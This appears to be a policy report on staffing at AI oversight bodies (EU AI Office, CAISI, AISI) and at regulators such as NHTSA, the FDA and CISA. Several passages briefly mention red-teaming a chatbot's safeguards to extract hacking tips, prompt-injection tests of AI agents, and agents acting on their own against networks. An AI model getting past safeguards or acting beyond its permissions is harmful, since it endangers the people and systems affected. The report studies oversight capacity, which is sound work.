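The office also represents the Commission in international talks on AI and helps coordinate a network of publicly backed computing centres, so its €46.5 million starting budget was not purely for enforcement, let alone for responding to incidents.

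New law has added to the office's work. The office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It has also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers at AI companies, and for firms that build on other firms' models, and staff have to read the reports that come in through each. The number of responsibilities the office has, sometimes put at well over 100, is a poor measure of its workload because answering a letter from a standards body and evaluating a frontier model each count as one.

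### CAISSI

The US government publishes no headcount for CAISI. A November Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), called the centre "tiny" and put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Its budget was the same in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

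If the centre spent its whole $10 million budget on staff, at $250,000 a year each including benefits and overheads, it could employ 40 people. AISI's budget, which also covers things like computing and grants, is about £330,000 ($440,000) per member of staff. At that rate, $10 million would support about 23 people. Any staff that other agencies or other parts of NIST lend and pay for would be additional. A few dozen is a reasonable guess, but anything from 20 to 60 would fit the evidence.

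CAISSI has a lot of work for its size. In slides for its advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) noted that the AI Action Plan names the agency in more than 25 recommended actions. Other parts of NIST do some of these, but CAISSI's own list was long. It evaluates American and Chinese models for general ability and for skills that could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. It also writes guidelines on evaluating models and securing agents, and chairs TRAINS, a taskforce through which CISA, the NSA and other agencies share expertise on national security risks from AI.

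Some of the workload comes from consultations. NIST received about 400 submissions when it asked for advice on the security of AI agents. Reading them at half an hour each would take one person five weeks, a noticeable amount of work for a team of 30. At the end of the slides, NIST asked its advisers, among other questions, how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

Since June 2026 the centre has also had more to test, because the administration has encouraged developers to offer their most advanced models for government assessment before release (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*). Its workload therefore depends partly on how many models companies choose to submit. Its budget has not changed, though a bill before Congress would raise it to $20 million.

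### How many people would be enough

Three estimates of what these bodies need have been widely repeated and perhaps influential. Voss wanted at least 200 people in the AI Office's compliance and safety units. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. In the US, Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the CAISSI bill, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million a year.

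Voss based the figure of 200 staff on a comparison with the UK institute and the EU's team for online platforms, but supervising a few dozen model developers may take more or fewer people than supervising platforms. The two units had 71 people in August 2026, a little over a third of what Voss asked for. The 2027 posts would bring them to just over half.

Christoph cites Pour Demain's figure in his account of the AI Office's powers, along with its finding that planned staff and money look inadequate for the enforcement ahead, but he does not give the calculation behind the figure. Voss counted both enforcement units, one of which deals with much more than general-purpose models, while Pour Demain counted only the people supervising those models. The two numbers, 160 and 200, are therefore not the ends of a range.

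Obernolte proposed an amendment raising the bill's $20 million to $100 million, then withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it and wanted to help find the right number. Members of both parties therefore agreed that $20 million was too little, but nobody had worked out how much would be enough.

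A careful estimate of the staff a testing body needs would start from its tasks. Suppose it expects twelve new models a year, and each takes eight people six weeks to evaluate. That is 576 person-weeks a year, or about 13 evaluators if each works 44 weeks. But companies don't space their releases evenly. If three models arrive at once, the body needs 24 evaluators, nearly twice the average. Doubling the number of people per evaluation doubles both figures.

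All of these inputs are invented, but the real ones could be found, at least for testing. AISI has evaluated more than 30 models and could probably say how many person-weeks each took. Publishing those figures would do more to settle the argument over how many evaluators governments need than another comparison between agencies. The figures would not cover incidents, because those are not planned in advance.

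Voss's 200 and Obernolte's $100 million are judgements, and Pour Demain's 160 is best treated as one until its basis is clearer. They may still be right, and CAISSI in particular looks very small for its list of tasks on almost any assumption. But they can't show that staff is what limits a body, because the same people would give the same numbers whether or not companies were handing over their models.

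### Gaps at the top

All three bodies have had trouble filling or keeping their senior posts, and CAISI has had the most. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, the Associated Press reported. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason and expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. It had not done so by November, when Arvind Raman was running both the centre and its parent agency, NIST.

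The AI Office was slow to fill senior posts. In autumn 2025, more than a year after it started work, it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had become chief scientific adviser by August 2026, but the office had spent most of its preparation for enforcement without the person meant to lead on the science of evaluating models.

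AISI had gaps in its leadership too, though they seem to have done less damage. Its former director had been interim head of AI at the parent department since August 2025 (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). In May 2026 Adam Beaumont was the institute's interim director. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, gave up her full-time role at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). By the end of November the institute had two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

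A vacant leadership post matters more in an emergency, when someone has to decide whether to pull evaluators off a test, call a company's chief executive or tell a minister that nobody knows yet what happened. An acting director can make these decisions, but perhaps not as well while also running an agency with laboratories and many other responsibilities. Still, AISI published its Mythos findings under an interim director, so a body can work without a permanent one.

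It is hard to tell whether staffing is the bottleneck at CAISSI. That would require knowing both how many people work there and what they produce, and the public can see neither now that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why it stopped.

The centre may also be losing senior people to the White House. The administration planned to move three officials there to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. Three people would be 5% to 15% of a staff of 20 to 60. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics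 shape the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new government body. Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). By November the White House said Trump had formally established the force.

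More is known about the force's role than about its staff. Coordination doesn't necessarily take many technical staff, but it does take some who can tell whether a company's account of an incident makes sense, or quick access to such people elsewhere. The title of Geller's article suggests that this expertise is one of the force's main problems.

CISA's absence makes the problem worse, because even after its staff losses CISA has the contacts at power companies, hospitals and water utilities that a body dealing with critical infrastructure would need. It also sits on CAISI's TRAINS taskforce, so the government already had a group in which people who test models worked with people who help victims of cyberattacks. A force without CISA would have to build its own contacts, which takes years, or borrow them from CISA staff who are already stretched.

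Earlier, in the summer, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to find software vulnerabilities, coordinate security reviews and manage access to some advanced models. Morris noted that CAISSI was also missing from its list of participating agencies. The federal government has few people who understand advanced models, and it has been setting up new bodies without including the agencies where those people work.

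### Evaluators and incident responders

The figures for all three bodies count people who study or supervise models. They don't show how many of those people could be assigned to a live incident, and that number is probably much smaller.

Testing AI systems and investigating incidents are overlapping jobs. CAISSI, for example, built a copy of a common office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and used it to study how attackers hijack AI agents with planted instructions. Someone who has run that test would be well placed to judge whether an agent in a real incident had followed a planted instruction, as in an ordinary attack, or acted on its own, as in a control incident.

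An evaluator works under much better conditions than an incident responder. Evaluators can choose when to start and can put thousands of questions to a model to see which ones get past its safeguards. AISI's red team, which tries to break models' safeguards, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A responder starts with whatever logs the company kept, from a system that somebody else built and may have already shut down. This work requires the forensic skills of a cyber response team, and a good evaluator may have none of them.

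The bodies' descriptions of their own work reflect this. AISI lists testing, advising policymakers and research. It comes closest to an incident role in the notice for its director, who must support decisions in "time-critical and high-risk contexts". Narayan told Parliament in March that AISI's close work with developers lets the two sides share information and reduce risks (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). This works as long as the developers want to share. The AI Office comes closest to giving a number, since Virkkunen said that many of the safety unit's technical people had a background in cybersecurity. But that describes their previous work, and the Commission hired them to supervise companies.

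Any of these bodies could move evaluators to an incident, but this would take them away from their usual work. Lending ten people for a month would take at most a tenth of AISI's technical staff, but could take a third of CAISI's entire staff. Models awaiting assessment at CAISI would then have to wait longer or be released without one.

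## Vacancies at the regulators that investigate harm from AI in use

Most harm from AI in use never reaches the bodies that test advanced models. If a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, or the software in a scanner misses a tumour, the case goes to the regulator that already covers cars or medical devices. These regulators have investigated faulty products for decades, and they usually have a legal power to demand the manufacturer's records, which the bodies that test models in Britain and the United States lack. In the EU, for example, "market surveillance authorities", the national bodies that check products already on sale, can request documents, evaluate AI systems and impose fines (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). A regulator with those powers is less likely to be delayed by waiting for records, so if it falls behind, a shortage of staff is a more plausible reason.

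Counts of AI specialists at these regulators are rare. Most of the evidence concerns total staff, losses and caseload.

### Driverless cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States and investigates defects. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) explains that cars that need little or nothing from a driver mostly run as services in a few cities, but many privately owned cars already have features that do some of the driving. At a hearing covered in Transportation Today's *Congress members warn ‘gutting’ NHTSA puts Americans at risk*, Senator Maria Cantwell said that in 2024 the agency linked Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system, to hundreds of crashes, at least 13 of them fatal.

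NHTSA had 675 employees in 2023 and 805 in the 2024 fiscal year, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2025 it cut about 4% of its staff. The administration then offered employees money to leave, and the agency was set to shrink from 772 people to 555, according to congressional data cited by Burnett in *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules*.

A drop from 805 employees in 2024 to 555 is a loss of 31%. An NHTSA spokesman had defended the February cuts by saying that the previous administration had expanded the agency by 30% and that it was still "considerably larger" than four years earlier. If the agency grew by 30% to reach 805, it started from about 620, so with 555 people it would be about a tenth smaller than before the expansion.

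Mallett (2026), of the Congressional Research Service, reports a smaller drop, 23%, between fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The figures are in full-time equivalents, which count someone who leaves halfway through the year as half a person, so the 2025 figure probably already includes some of the loss.

Automation specialists seem to have fared worse than other staff. Ionescu (2025), summarising the Washington Post in *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous*, reports that the February cuts alone removed almost half of the team that oversees autonomous vehicle safety. Cantwell said that the Office of Automation, which oversees the technology, had at one point been down to four people.

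Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, nevertheless said in July 2025 that his department had not cut any "safety-critical" employees, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Jonathan Morrison, then the nominee to run NHTSA, insisted that the agency would lose no oversight capacity. Whether Duffy was right depends on which jobs he counted as safety-critical. A team that lost almost half its members seems unlikely to oversee as much as before, unless many of them had been doing other work.

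How people left may explain the heavy losses among the specialists. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes buyouts, retirements and dismissals of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with little job protection. None of these is based on which staff the agency needs. Automated driving is a young field, and NHTSA had added 130 people in one year, so its automation team probably had a large share of recent hires.

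The agency was not fully equipped in 2024, though. The Transportation Department had identified skill gaps in a 2016 survey, but the GAO reported in 2020 that it had not tracked whether its efforts to close them were working. The GAO expected some gaps in overseeing automated technology to persist. In 2026 it still found that the department had not consistently assessed skill and staffing gaps in its most important jobs.

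A regulator can lose specialists like these while its vacancy rate improves. Suppose an agency has filled 18 of its 20 approved investigator posts, a vacancy rate of 10%. Twelve of the investigators are generalists who look into brakes, tyres and airbags, and six are specialists in automated driving. Each investigator closes two cases a year, so the agency can close 24 ordinary cases and 12 automated driving cases a year.

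The government then abolishes four posts, two of them empty and two held by specialists. Two more specialists resign, and the agency can't find others, so it hires generalists instead. All 16 remaining posts are now filled, so the vacancy rate is zero. The agency can close 28 ordinary cases a year, more than before, but only four cases on automated driving.

Total output has fallen by 11%, from 36 cases to 32, which may not alarm anyone, but output on automated driving has fallen by two thirds. If 12 automated driving cases arrive every year, their backlog grows by eight a year, at least until some of the generalists learn the work. Someone looking only at headcount, vacancies and total output could not detect this.

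### Investigations before and after the cuts

The obvious test of the cuts at NHTSA is whether its investigations now take longer, though they were already slow before the cuts. The Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed the agency's own targets, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The inspector general also found that NHTSA's defects office had missed its time goals for all five types of investigation examined, even though the office had reorganised and modernised its data systems.

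So if investigations run late in 2026, the cuts can't be the whole reason. Measuring how much delay they added would require a second audit that used the same method on cases opened since 2025.

The number of investigations is easier to find than their length, but it is a poor guide to capacity. NHTSA conducted 224 defect investigations under President Biden and began 103 in President Trump's first term, according to *Don't throw auto safety in reverse* by the advocacy group Kids and Car Safety. The number more than doubled while the staff grew by 30% at most, so staff growth can't account for most of the increase. The priorities of the agency's leaders probably account for some of it, and a rise in complaints or a habit of opening smaller cases may also have contributed.

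For the same reason, the number of investigations NHTSA opens is weak evidence that it has enough staff. Foley & Lardner counted more than 30 that the agency opened or upgraded after January 2025, while it was losing about a quarter of its staff. An agency can open a case with a few people and a public notice, but finishing one takes engineers who can go through crash data and the manufacturer's records. A shortage of those engineers would show up only later, in cases that stay open.

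NHTSA's defects office also has to divide its time between automated driving and every other kind of vehicle defect. In July 2025 it had a number of investigations open into driver assistance systems and self-driving vehicles, including some involving Tesla, according to Insurance Journal. The newest entry in NHTSA's public register of investigations, opened on 19 November 2026, concerns breathalysers that stop a drunk driver from starting a car. The petition behind it was dated 11 August, 100 days earlier. One petition doesn't establish a typical wait, but researchers could use the dates in the register to calculate how long cases took before and after 2025, with a separate figure for automated driving.

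The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of transport accidents and makes recommendations, has lost fewer people. Its staff fell 7%, from 445 in the 2024 fiscal year to 416 at the end of September 2025, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. The board attributed the drop to retirements and other departures combined with the federal hiring freeze, and expected more people to leave in 2026. The NTSB could find the cause of a driverless car crash while NHTSA was short of specialists, but it covers every mode of transport and can't order a recall.

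### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI in the United States, mainly through its Center for Devices and Radiological Health. The centre had 2,260 staff in 2024, MedTech Dive reported. It used to publish its headcount each year but left the figure out of its 2025 annual report, and a spokesman for its parent department did not supply one when asked.

ProPublica estimated in August 2025 that the centre had lost about 22% of its workforce, which would be roughly 500 people. The estimate is believable, since the FDA as a whole lost about 21% of its staff, more than 4,400 people, between September 2024 and January 2026, according to federal personnel data reported by MedTech Dive.

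The losses came in stages. In mid-February 2025 the FDA dismissed many probationary employees. A lawyer who spoke to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation, estimated that about 200 of them worked on devices. The device centre lost 17 people from its office for technology innovation and seven from its director's office, according to RAPS's *Firing of FDA probationary staff creates widespread uncertainty*. The dismissals also shrank the teams that regulate AI and digital health. Those dismissed included AI researchers and staff with doctorates who helped evaluate imaging devices, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center*.

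Within about a week, the FDA was asking many of the employees it had dismissed to come back. An anonymous employee told RAPS that most of the dismissed reviewers on their team had received the request, and that the same seemed to be true across the centre. This account is about reviewers, who assess products before they go on sale, and doesn't establish how many AI researchers returned.

On 1 April the FDA laid off 3,500 people, about 200 of them from the device centre. This time it spared the reviewers and mostly cut administrative jobs, according to Citeline's *CDRH Staff Cuts Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers*. The two rounds cut about 400 people from the centre, and many of the first 200 returned. If ProPublica's estimate is right, at least 100 more people, and probably many more, left by some other route, so recalling dismissed reviewers did not bring them back. Sean Boyd,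 a former director of the centre's regulatory programmes, told MedTech Dive that many of the centre's staff had been eligible to retire or had decided to go.

Outsiders expected the cuts to slow approvals, and some expected devices containing AI to be particularly affected. Jason Brooke, a lawyer who advises digital health companies, warned that the cuts would add "months if not years" to the time it takes to get products to market, Healthcare Dive reported.

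In 2025 the centre received 21,780 submissions, 5% more than the year before, yet MedTech Dive reported that its review times were on track. If the centre had about 1,760 people left, it handled roughly 12 submissions per employee, up from nine. The load on each reviewer must have risen by less, because many of those who left were not reviewers. These figures cover all devices, so reviews of the small share that contain AI could still have been delayed.

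The review times may have held up because the FDA's device centre protected that work. Device companies pay the FDA fees, and in return the centre commits to goals under a five-year agreement, which also includes a hiring requirement. This gives managers a strong reason to put reviews first when staff are short. In its 2025 annual report, the centre acknowledged that the year's changes had "required us to adjust our pace and focus our efforts".

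Warnings to the public seem to have suffered more. The number of notices about recalls and safety problems fell after the April layoffs, and a former employee told MedTech Dive there were "almost none". Two former employees said the new notices contained mistakes or were harder to understand. One notice described a set of blood collection tubes as recalled before they had been.

Part of the fall in warnings may be a return to normal, because the centre had deliberately issued more in 2024, and in some months of early 2023 it had posted as few as three. But the fall also fits the timing of the April layoffs, which hit communications and consumer education. Review happens before a device reaches patients, but once a diagnostic program has started to miss tumours, someone has to tell hospitals quickly and correctly. The people who do that may count as administrative staff, so the FDA could have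 kept every engineer and still become slower to issue warnings.

### Cyber posts in the British government

In the 2023–24 financial year, one in three cyber security roles in the British government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, according to *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, by the National Audit Office (NAO). The NAO, which audits public spending for Parliament, called skills gaps the biggest risk to making the government more resilient. Its full audit, *Government cyber resilience* (2025), reports that in several departments more than half of the posts in cyber security teams were empty.

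Computer Weekly reported that the auditors interviewed officials from the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's central digital office, as well as cyber staff from departments and the British Library. They also used independent 2024 assessments of 58 critical IT systems.

The one-in-three figure counts both empty posts and posts filled by temporary staff. No work gets done in an empty post, but a temporary worker may be as good as a permanent one, or better. Temporary staff cost more, however, and a department may lose the person who knows its systems when a contract ends. Reliance on temporary staff is greatest among specialist security architects, who design how systems are protected. Of those in post, 70% were on temporary contracts.

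These staff would be among the first to deal with an attack on an AI system that a department uses. The audit found that departments were weak at things these staff would need, including monitoring systems and planning a response. The National Cyber Security Centre managed 430 incidents between September 2023 and August 2024 and assessed 89 of them as nationally significant. Vacancies may well have contributed to the weak monitoring, but so may old equipment, which filling every post would not have replaced. Departments were still running at least 228 outdated systems, and the government didn't know how vulnerable these were.

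Members of Parliament who followed up the audit in 2025 were still using the one-in-three figure. According to UKAuthority's *MPs highlight gaps in Whitehall's cyber resilience*, they recommended that the Cabinet Office estimate how many cyber vacancies needed filling, which suggests that the government did not know. The audit covered the government's own defences, so it is much weaker evidence about the British regulators that would investigate a faulty medical device or an unsafe car.

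### National authorities under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, but member states handle most other enforcement of the AI Act. Each had to name at least two authorities by 2 August 2025. One is the market surveillance authority, which would investigate an AI product that caused harm. The other is the notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that check high-risk systems before sale.

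*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of countries' plans, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Marcelin found that seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries. According to a Future of Life Institute tracker, by 17 June 2026 nine countries had named both authorities, another 12 had named one or at least proposed or announced their choices, and six had named none. The nine were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Italy was the only one of the EU's five most populous countries among them.

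Spain and Portugal are both in the middle group, but Spain is further along. It set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023 and has only to decide who will act as notifying authority. In Portugal, a junior minister had made an announcement about one of the two authorities, but there was no decision on the other. People harmed by an AI product have an agency to complain to in Spain, but may not yet have one in Portugal.

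Countries that count as ready can also have gaps. Denmark passed its law early, and the tracker lists its Agency for Digital Government as the coordinating authority. But Denmark had not named a supervisor for new duties on chatbots and manipulated images when they took effect in August 2026, according to the newspaper report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* ("EU rules for artificial intelligence apply but Danish complaints route missing", B.T., 2026).

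Governments still have to find staff for the authorities they name. Cyprus put everything under its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities and planned a national AI office to coordinate them. Ireland's approach sends AI cases to inspectors who know the product and already have colleagues, budgets and legal powers, but each body then needs somebody who understands AI. A hypothetical country that wanted two specialists in each of 15 regulators, so that one could cover for the other, would need 30 people. A single authority there might handle the same caseload with ten, but it would have to get its knowledge of lifts and insulin pumps from elsewhere.

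Article 70 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and staff and to review what the authorities need every year. Member states must also report on those needs to the Commission by 2 August 2025 and every two years after that. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where the member states are represented, for discussion and possible recommendations.

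In June 2025 Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for technology, sent governments *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a letter with a form attached. The form has detailed questions about which authority does what and under which law, but its questions about resources are vaguer. Governments are asked to report on the authorities' money and staff, assess whether they are adequate, and explain how notifying authorities make sure they have enough competent people, including experts in information technology, AI and law. The form has no such question about the market surveillance authorities, which would do the investigating. It also has no question about how many of any authority's staff are technical or how many posts are empty, so two countries could both answer "adequate" and mean quite different things.

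No government appears to have published its report. The first round can't have been very informative even in private, because a government can't count the staff of an authority it hasn't named. Governments also have a reason to overstate their resources, since one that calls them inadequate is admitting that it has broken the Act. The European Commission can start legal proceedings against a country that fails to name a market surveillance authority, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*. In June 2026 the Board was still discussing progress in setting up the authorities, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

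When the authorities start hiring, they will compete with each other and with the AI Office. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Brussels and the member states are building up their oversight at the same time from the same small pool of people, and that expertise in AI agents is particularly scarce. A small country's telecoms regulator may lose a good candidate for its first AI investigator to Brussels, which would leave the EU as a whole no better staffed. The next reports on resources are due in August 2027.

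## What CISA lost in 2025 and how it is rebuilding

CISA is a better example of what happens when a public body loses experienced technical people than the EU's national authorities, most of which have barely started. It had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and lost roughly 1,000 of them, most within five months. Reporters and members of Congress followed the losses closely, which makes CISA the best-documented case of a response agency shrinking fast.

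### How people left

Probationary employees were among the first to go. They included members of CISA's red teams, who simulate attacks to find an organisation's weaknesses (Bhakta, 2026, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*).

In April 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, offered its staff early retirement or deferred resignation, in which people agree to quit but stay on the payroll for some months. *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025) reports that more than 600 people, and possibly closer to 700, left CISA in the second round of departures. An employee told Geller in June that the agency was "down to around 2,200". That figure excludes contractors, many of whom stopped working for CISA after the government cancelled their contracts.

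More layoffs followed in the autumn, and DHS forced some CISA staff to move to its other offices. In October Walkinshaw and three colleagues asked the department what it had done beforehand to assess the effect on national cyber defence. In another letter from late 2025, quoted by ArcaMax, members of Congress complained that DHS and CISA "have refused to share final numbers" on departures.

The fullest tally became public in January 2026, when Thompson put an internal CISA report into the record of a House hearing. The report, which Cybersecurity Dive obtained, lists at least 998 resignations, layoffs and transfers since the start of the administration, including 65 forced moves to other agencies. The employee's June estimate was almost the same even though it came before the autumn layoffs, so it was probably a little high.

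Gottumukkala told lawmakers in February 2026 that about 70 employees had moved from CISA to other parts of DHS and just over 30 had transferred in, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026). That is a net loss of about 40 people, but CISA would have lost about 70 analysts if everyone who left was an analyst and no one who arrived was.

### A third, or more, or less

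The common estimate that CISA lost a third of its staff is fair, though the share depends on when the count starts and ends.

| Starting point | Fall to 2,389 staff | Fall to 2,200 staff |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,300 employees in January 2025 | 28% | 33% |
| 3,732 funded posts in fiscal year 2025 | 36% | 41% |

The right baseline for measuring how much experience CISA lost is the 3,300 employees it had in January 2025. The 3,732 funded posts are the baseline for measuring how far the agency is from the size it had money for. About 430 of those posts were already empty in January 2025, so the larger percentages, which are based on funded posts, include a shortage that the administration inherited.

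CISA's headcount in mid-2026 is less certain, but it was probably between 2,200 and 2,400. The latest count MeriTalk could report in June was 2,389. Andersen had told Congress in March that staffing had fallen further during that year's funding lapse, without giving a figure. Mullin's "about 2,200" in June may reflect that fall, or he may have been repeating an estimate that had circulated since the previous summer. Adding the 998 departures back to 2,389 gives 3,387, so CISA may also have started with closer to 3,400 people than 3,300.

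The vacancy rate also depends on the number of posts. The administration asked Congress to reduce posts to 2,649 for fiscal year 2026, which would have lowered the vacancy rate from 36% to 10% with the same 2,389 people. According to CyberMaterial's summary of the March 2026 hearing, Andersen still spoke of about 1,000 vacancies, which suggests he was using something close to the old number of posts.

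### Which divisions lost most

The best public breakdown comes from the fiscal 2026 budget request, which Federal News Network reported division by division.

| Division | Funded posts, 2025 | Posts requested, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,267 | 1,063 | −16% |
| Infrastructure security | 343 | 325 | −5% |
| Integrated operations | 827 | 500 | −40% |
| Mission support | 788 | 570 | −28% |
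| Emergency communications | 104 | 80 | −23% |
| Risk management operations | 179 | 58 | −68% |
| Stakeholder engagement | 200 | 53 | −74% |
| Whole agency | 3,732 | 2,649 | −29% |

These are posts the administration wanted to remove, not a count of who left. Most of those in the cybersecurity division were empty or held by people already leaving under the DHS programme. The stakeholder engagement division, which managed CISA's dealings with companies and other partners, also lost staff. ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* cites a report that CISA had laid off almost all of the division's staff.

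In this breakdown, election security work accounted for 14 of the 1,083 posts, or about 1%. Noem often gave that work as the reason for the cuts, which she said fell where the agency "got off mission".

A larger group of posts does support part of her case. Federal News Network counted 224 posts in a chemical security programme whose legal authority expired in 2023, although MeriTalk put the number at 178. The programme's inspectors could no longer enforce its rules, so cutting their posts harmed the country less than cutting the same number of analysts would have. Even with the higher figure, the chemical and election posts together make up only 22% of the proposed cut.

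### What happened to CISA's services

CISA's threat hunting and incident response teams, which do the work closest to an AI incident, shrank in 2025. Threat hunters search networks for intruders who have got past the defences. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* lists reduced threat hunting among the year's main changes, and a former senior official told Axios that "with hundreds of less people, we are undoubtedly doing less". Andersen's account of six resignations in one day is more specific, though he was arguing for an end to the funding lapse and had a reason to stress the damage. Nobody has published how many hunters CISA had before and after the reductions.

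CISA also dismissed some members of its red teams, but the size of the loss is unknown. The loss matters more for AI incidents than it once did, because an AI agent that finds its own way through a misconfigured network behaves much like a red team. Red team members know how such break-ins unfold and would be useful in reconstructing one.

CISA also warns organisations when ransomware criminals may be about to attack them. David Stern, the driving force behind these warnings, has left the agency, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). There is no public evidence that the warnings stopped or slowed. His departure could matter a great deal if outsiders with tips were used to calling him, and CISA could easily check by comparing the number of warnings it sent each month before and after he left.

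Support in the regions shrank too. CISA has ten regional offices, whose advisers are often the agency's only contact with a small water utility or a county government. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said that acting officials held five of the ten regional director posts, according to CyberMaterial. Greig reports that industry leaders and state and local officials had told a senator about "reduced responsiveness and support". These complaints are better evidence than a headcount because they come from the people who use the service, but nobody has said how many made them or how long they waited for help.

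In October 2025, CISA stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes threat warnings to state and local governments. The organisation that runs the centre began charging fees, and many governments gave up their membership, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Gottumukkala defended the cut by saying that none of the roughly two dozen similar centres for other sectors received federal money. Hiring analysts at CISA would not reverse this loss, because it came from a decision about spending.

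CISA ended several free assessments, including reviews of how well an organisation manages incidents and how ready it is for ransomware (Alger, 2026). Alger's *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* attributes the decision to budget cuts and a shrinking workforce. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said a self-service questionnaire had replaced the assessments. A questionnaire can reach more organisations than visiting experts can, but it relies on small utilities knowing their own weaknesses.

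CISA shut down its election security team early in the administration but continued some election security work. A spokesperson told Matishak (2026, *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*) that the agency offered free vulnerability scans and opened a hub for sharing threat information before the November 2026 midterms. This fits Gottumukkala's distinction between protecting election systems, which he said would continue, and monitoring what Americans say about elections, which he said had ended.

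In May 2026 House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Andersen about a public code repository, reportedly run by a contractor's employee, that contained passwords and access keys for CISA's own systems. Some of the keys still worked 48 hours after CISA learned of the leak. The Democrats worried that CISA's much smaller workforce had contributed to the lapse. That is possible, especially if fewer CISA employees were left to supervise contractors, but they offered no evidence for it, and fully staffed organisations leak passwords too.

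### How attrition of 7.5% fits with losing a third

Gottumukkala compared CISA's 7.5% attrition rate with a government average of about 9.25%, but the 7.5% covered only "natural attrition", which normally means ordinary resignations and retirements. The figure can be accurate even though CISA lost a third of its staff.

A rate of 7.5% on 3,300 employees is about 250 people. Adding the 600 to 700 who took part in the DHS programme and the 65 forced reassignments gives about 910 to 1,010, a range that includes the internal report's total of 998. The figures are consistent if Gottumukkala's rate excluded everyone who took part in the programme or was reassigned by the department. However, they allow for at most about 90 dismissals and layoffs, which seems low after two rounds of them, so some people were probably counted in more than one category.

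His comparison with the rest of government is fair only if the federal average leaves out the same kinds of departure. Even then, it wouldn't show that CISA's staff were unusually content, because a buyout lowers natural attrition by drawing in people who would have left anyway. Someone who planned to retire in August 2025, for example, had good reason to take the government's offer in April, and would then count as a programme departure instead of natural attrition.

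The agency also defended itself by pointing to its output. Gottumukkala said that, besides helping victims and triaging incidents, CISA published more than 1,600 security products in 2025 and shared more than 2,500 threat and incident reports. In September 2025 Andersen, then another senior official at the agency, told CyberScoop that relationships with companies remained "exceedingly strong" and that CISA would "separate out the fluff".

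The 2025 totals are weak evidence of how well a smaller CISA performs because the agency began that year at nearly full strength. They also combine different kinds of work. A notice about a software flaw may take one analyst an hour, while helping a hospital rebuild its network may take a team several weeks, so an agency short of experienced responders could still publish many notices.

### The rebuilding

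Gottumukkala lost the acting director's job in February 2026, and Andersen replaced him. At the end of March, DHS approved Andersen's plan to hire 329 people for "critical" positions. That was a third as many people as had left, and the approval came two months after Gottumukkala had said "we have the staff that we need". The comparison with departures is rough, because not everyone who left was doing critical work and the new jobs may differ from the old ones.

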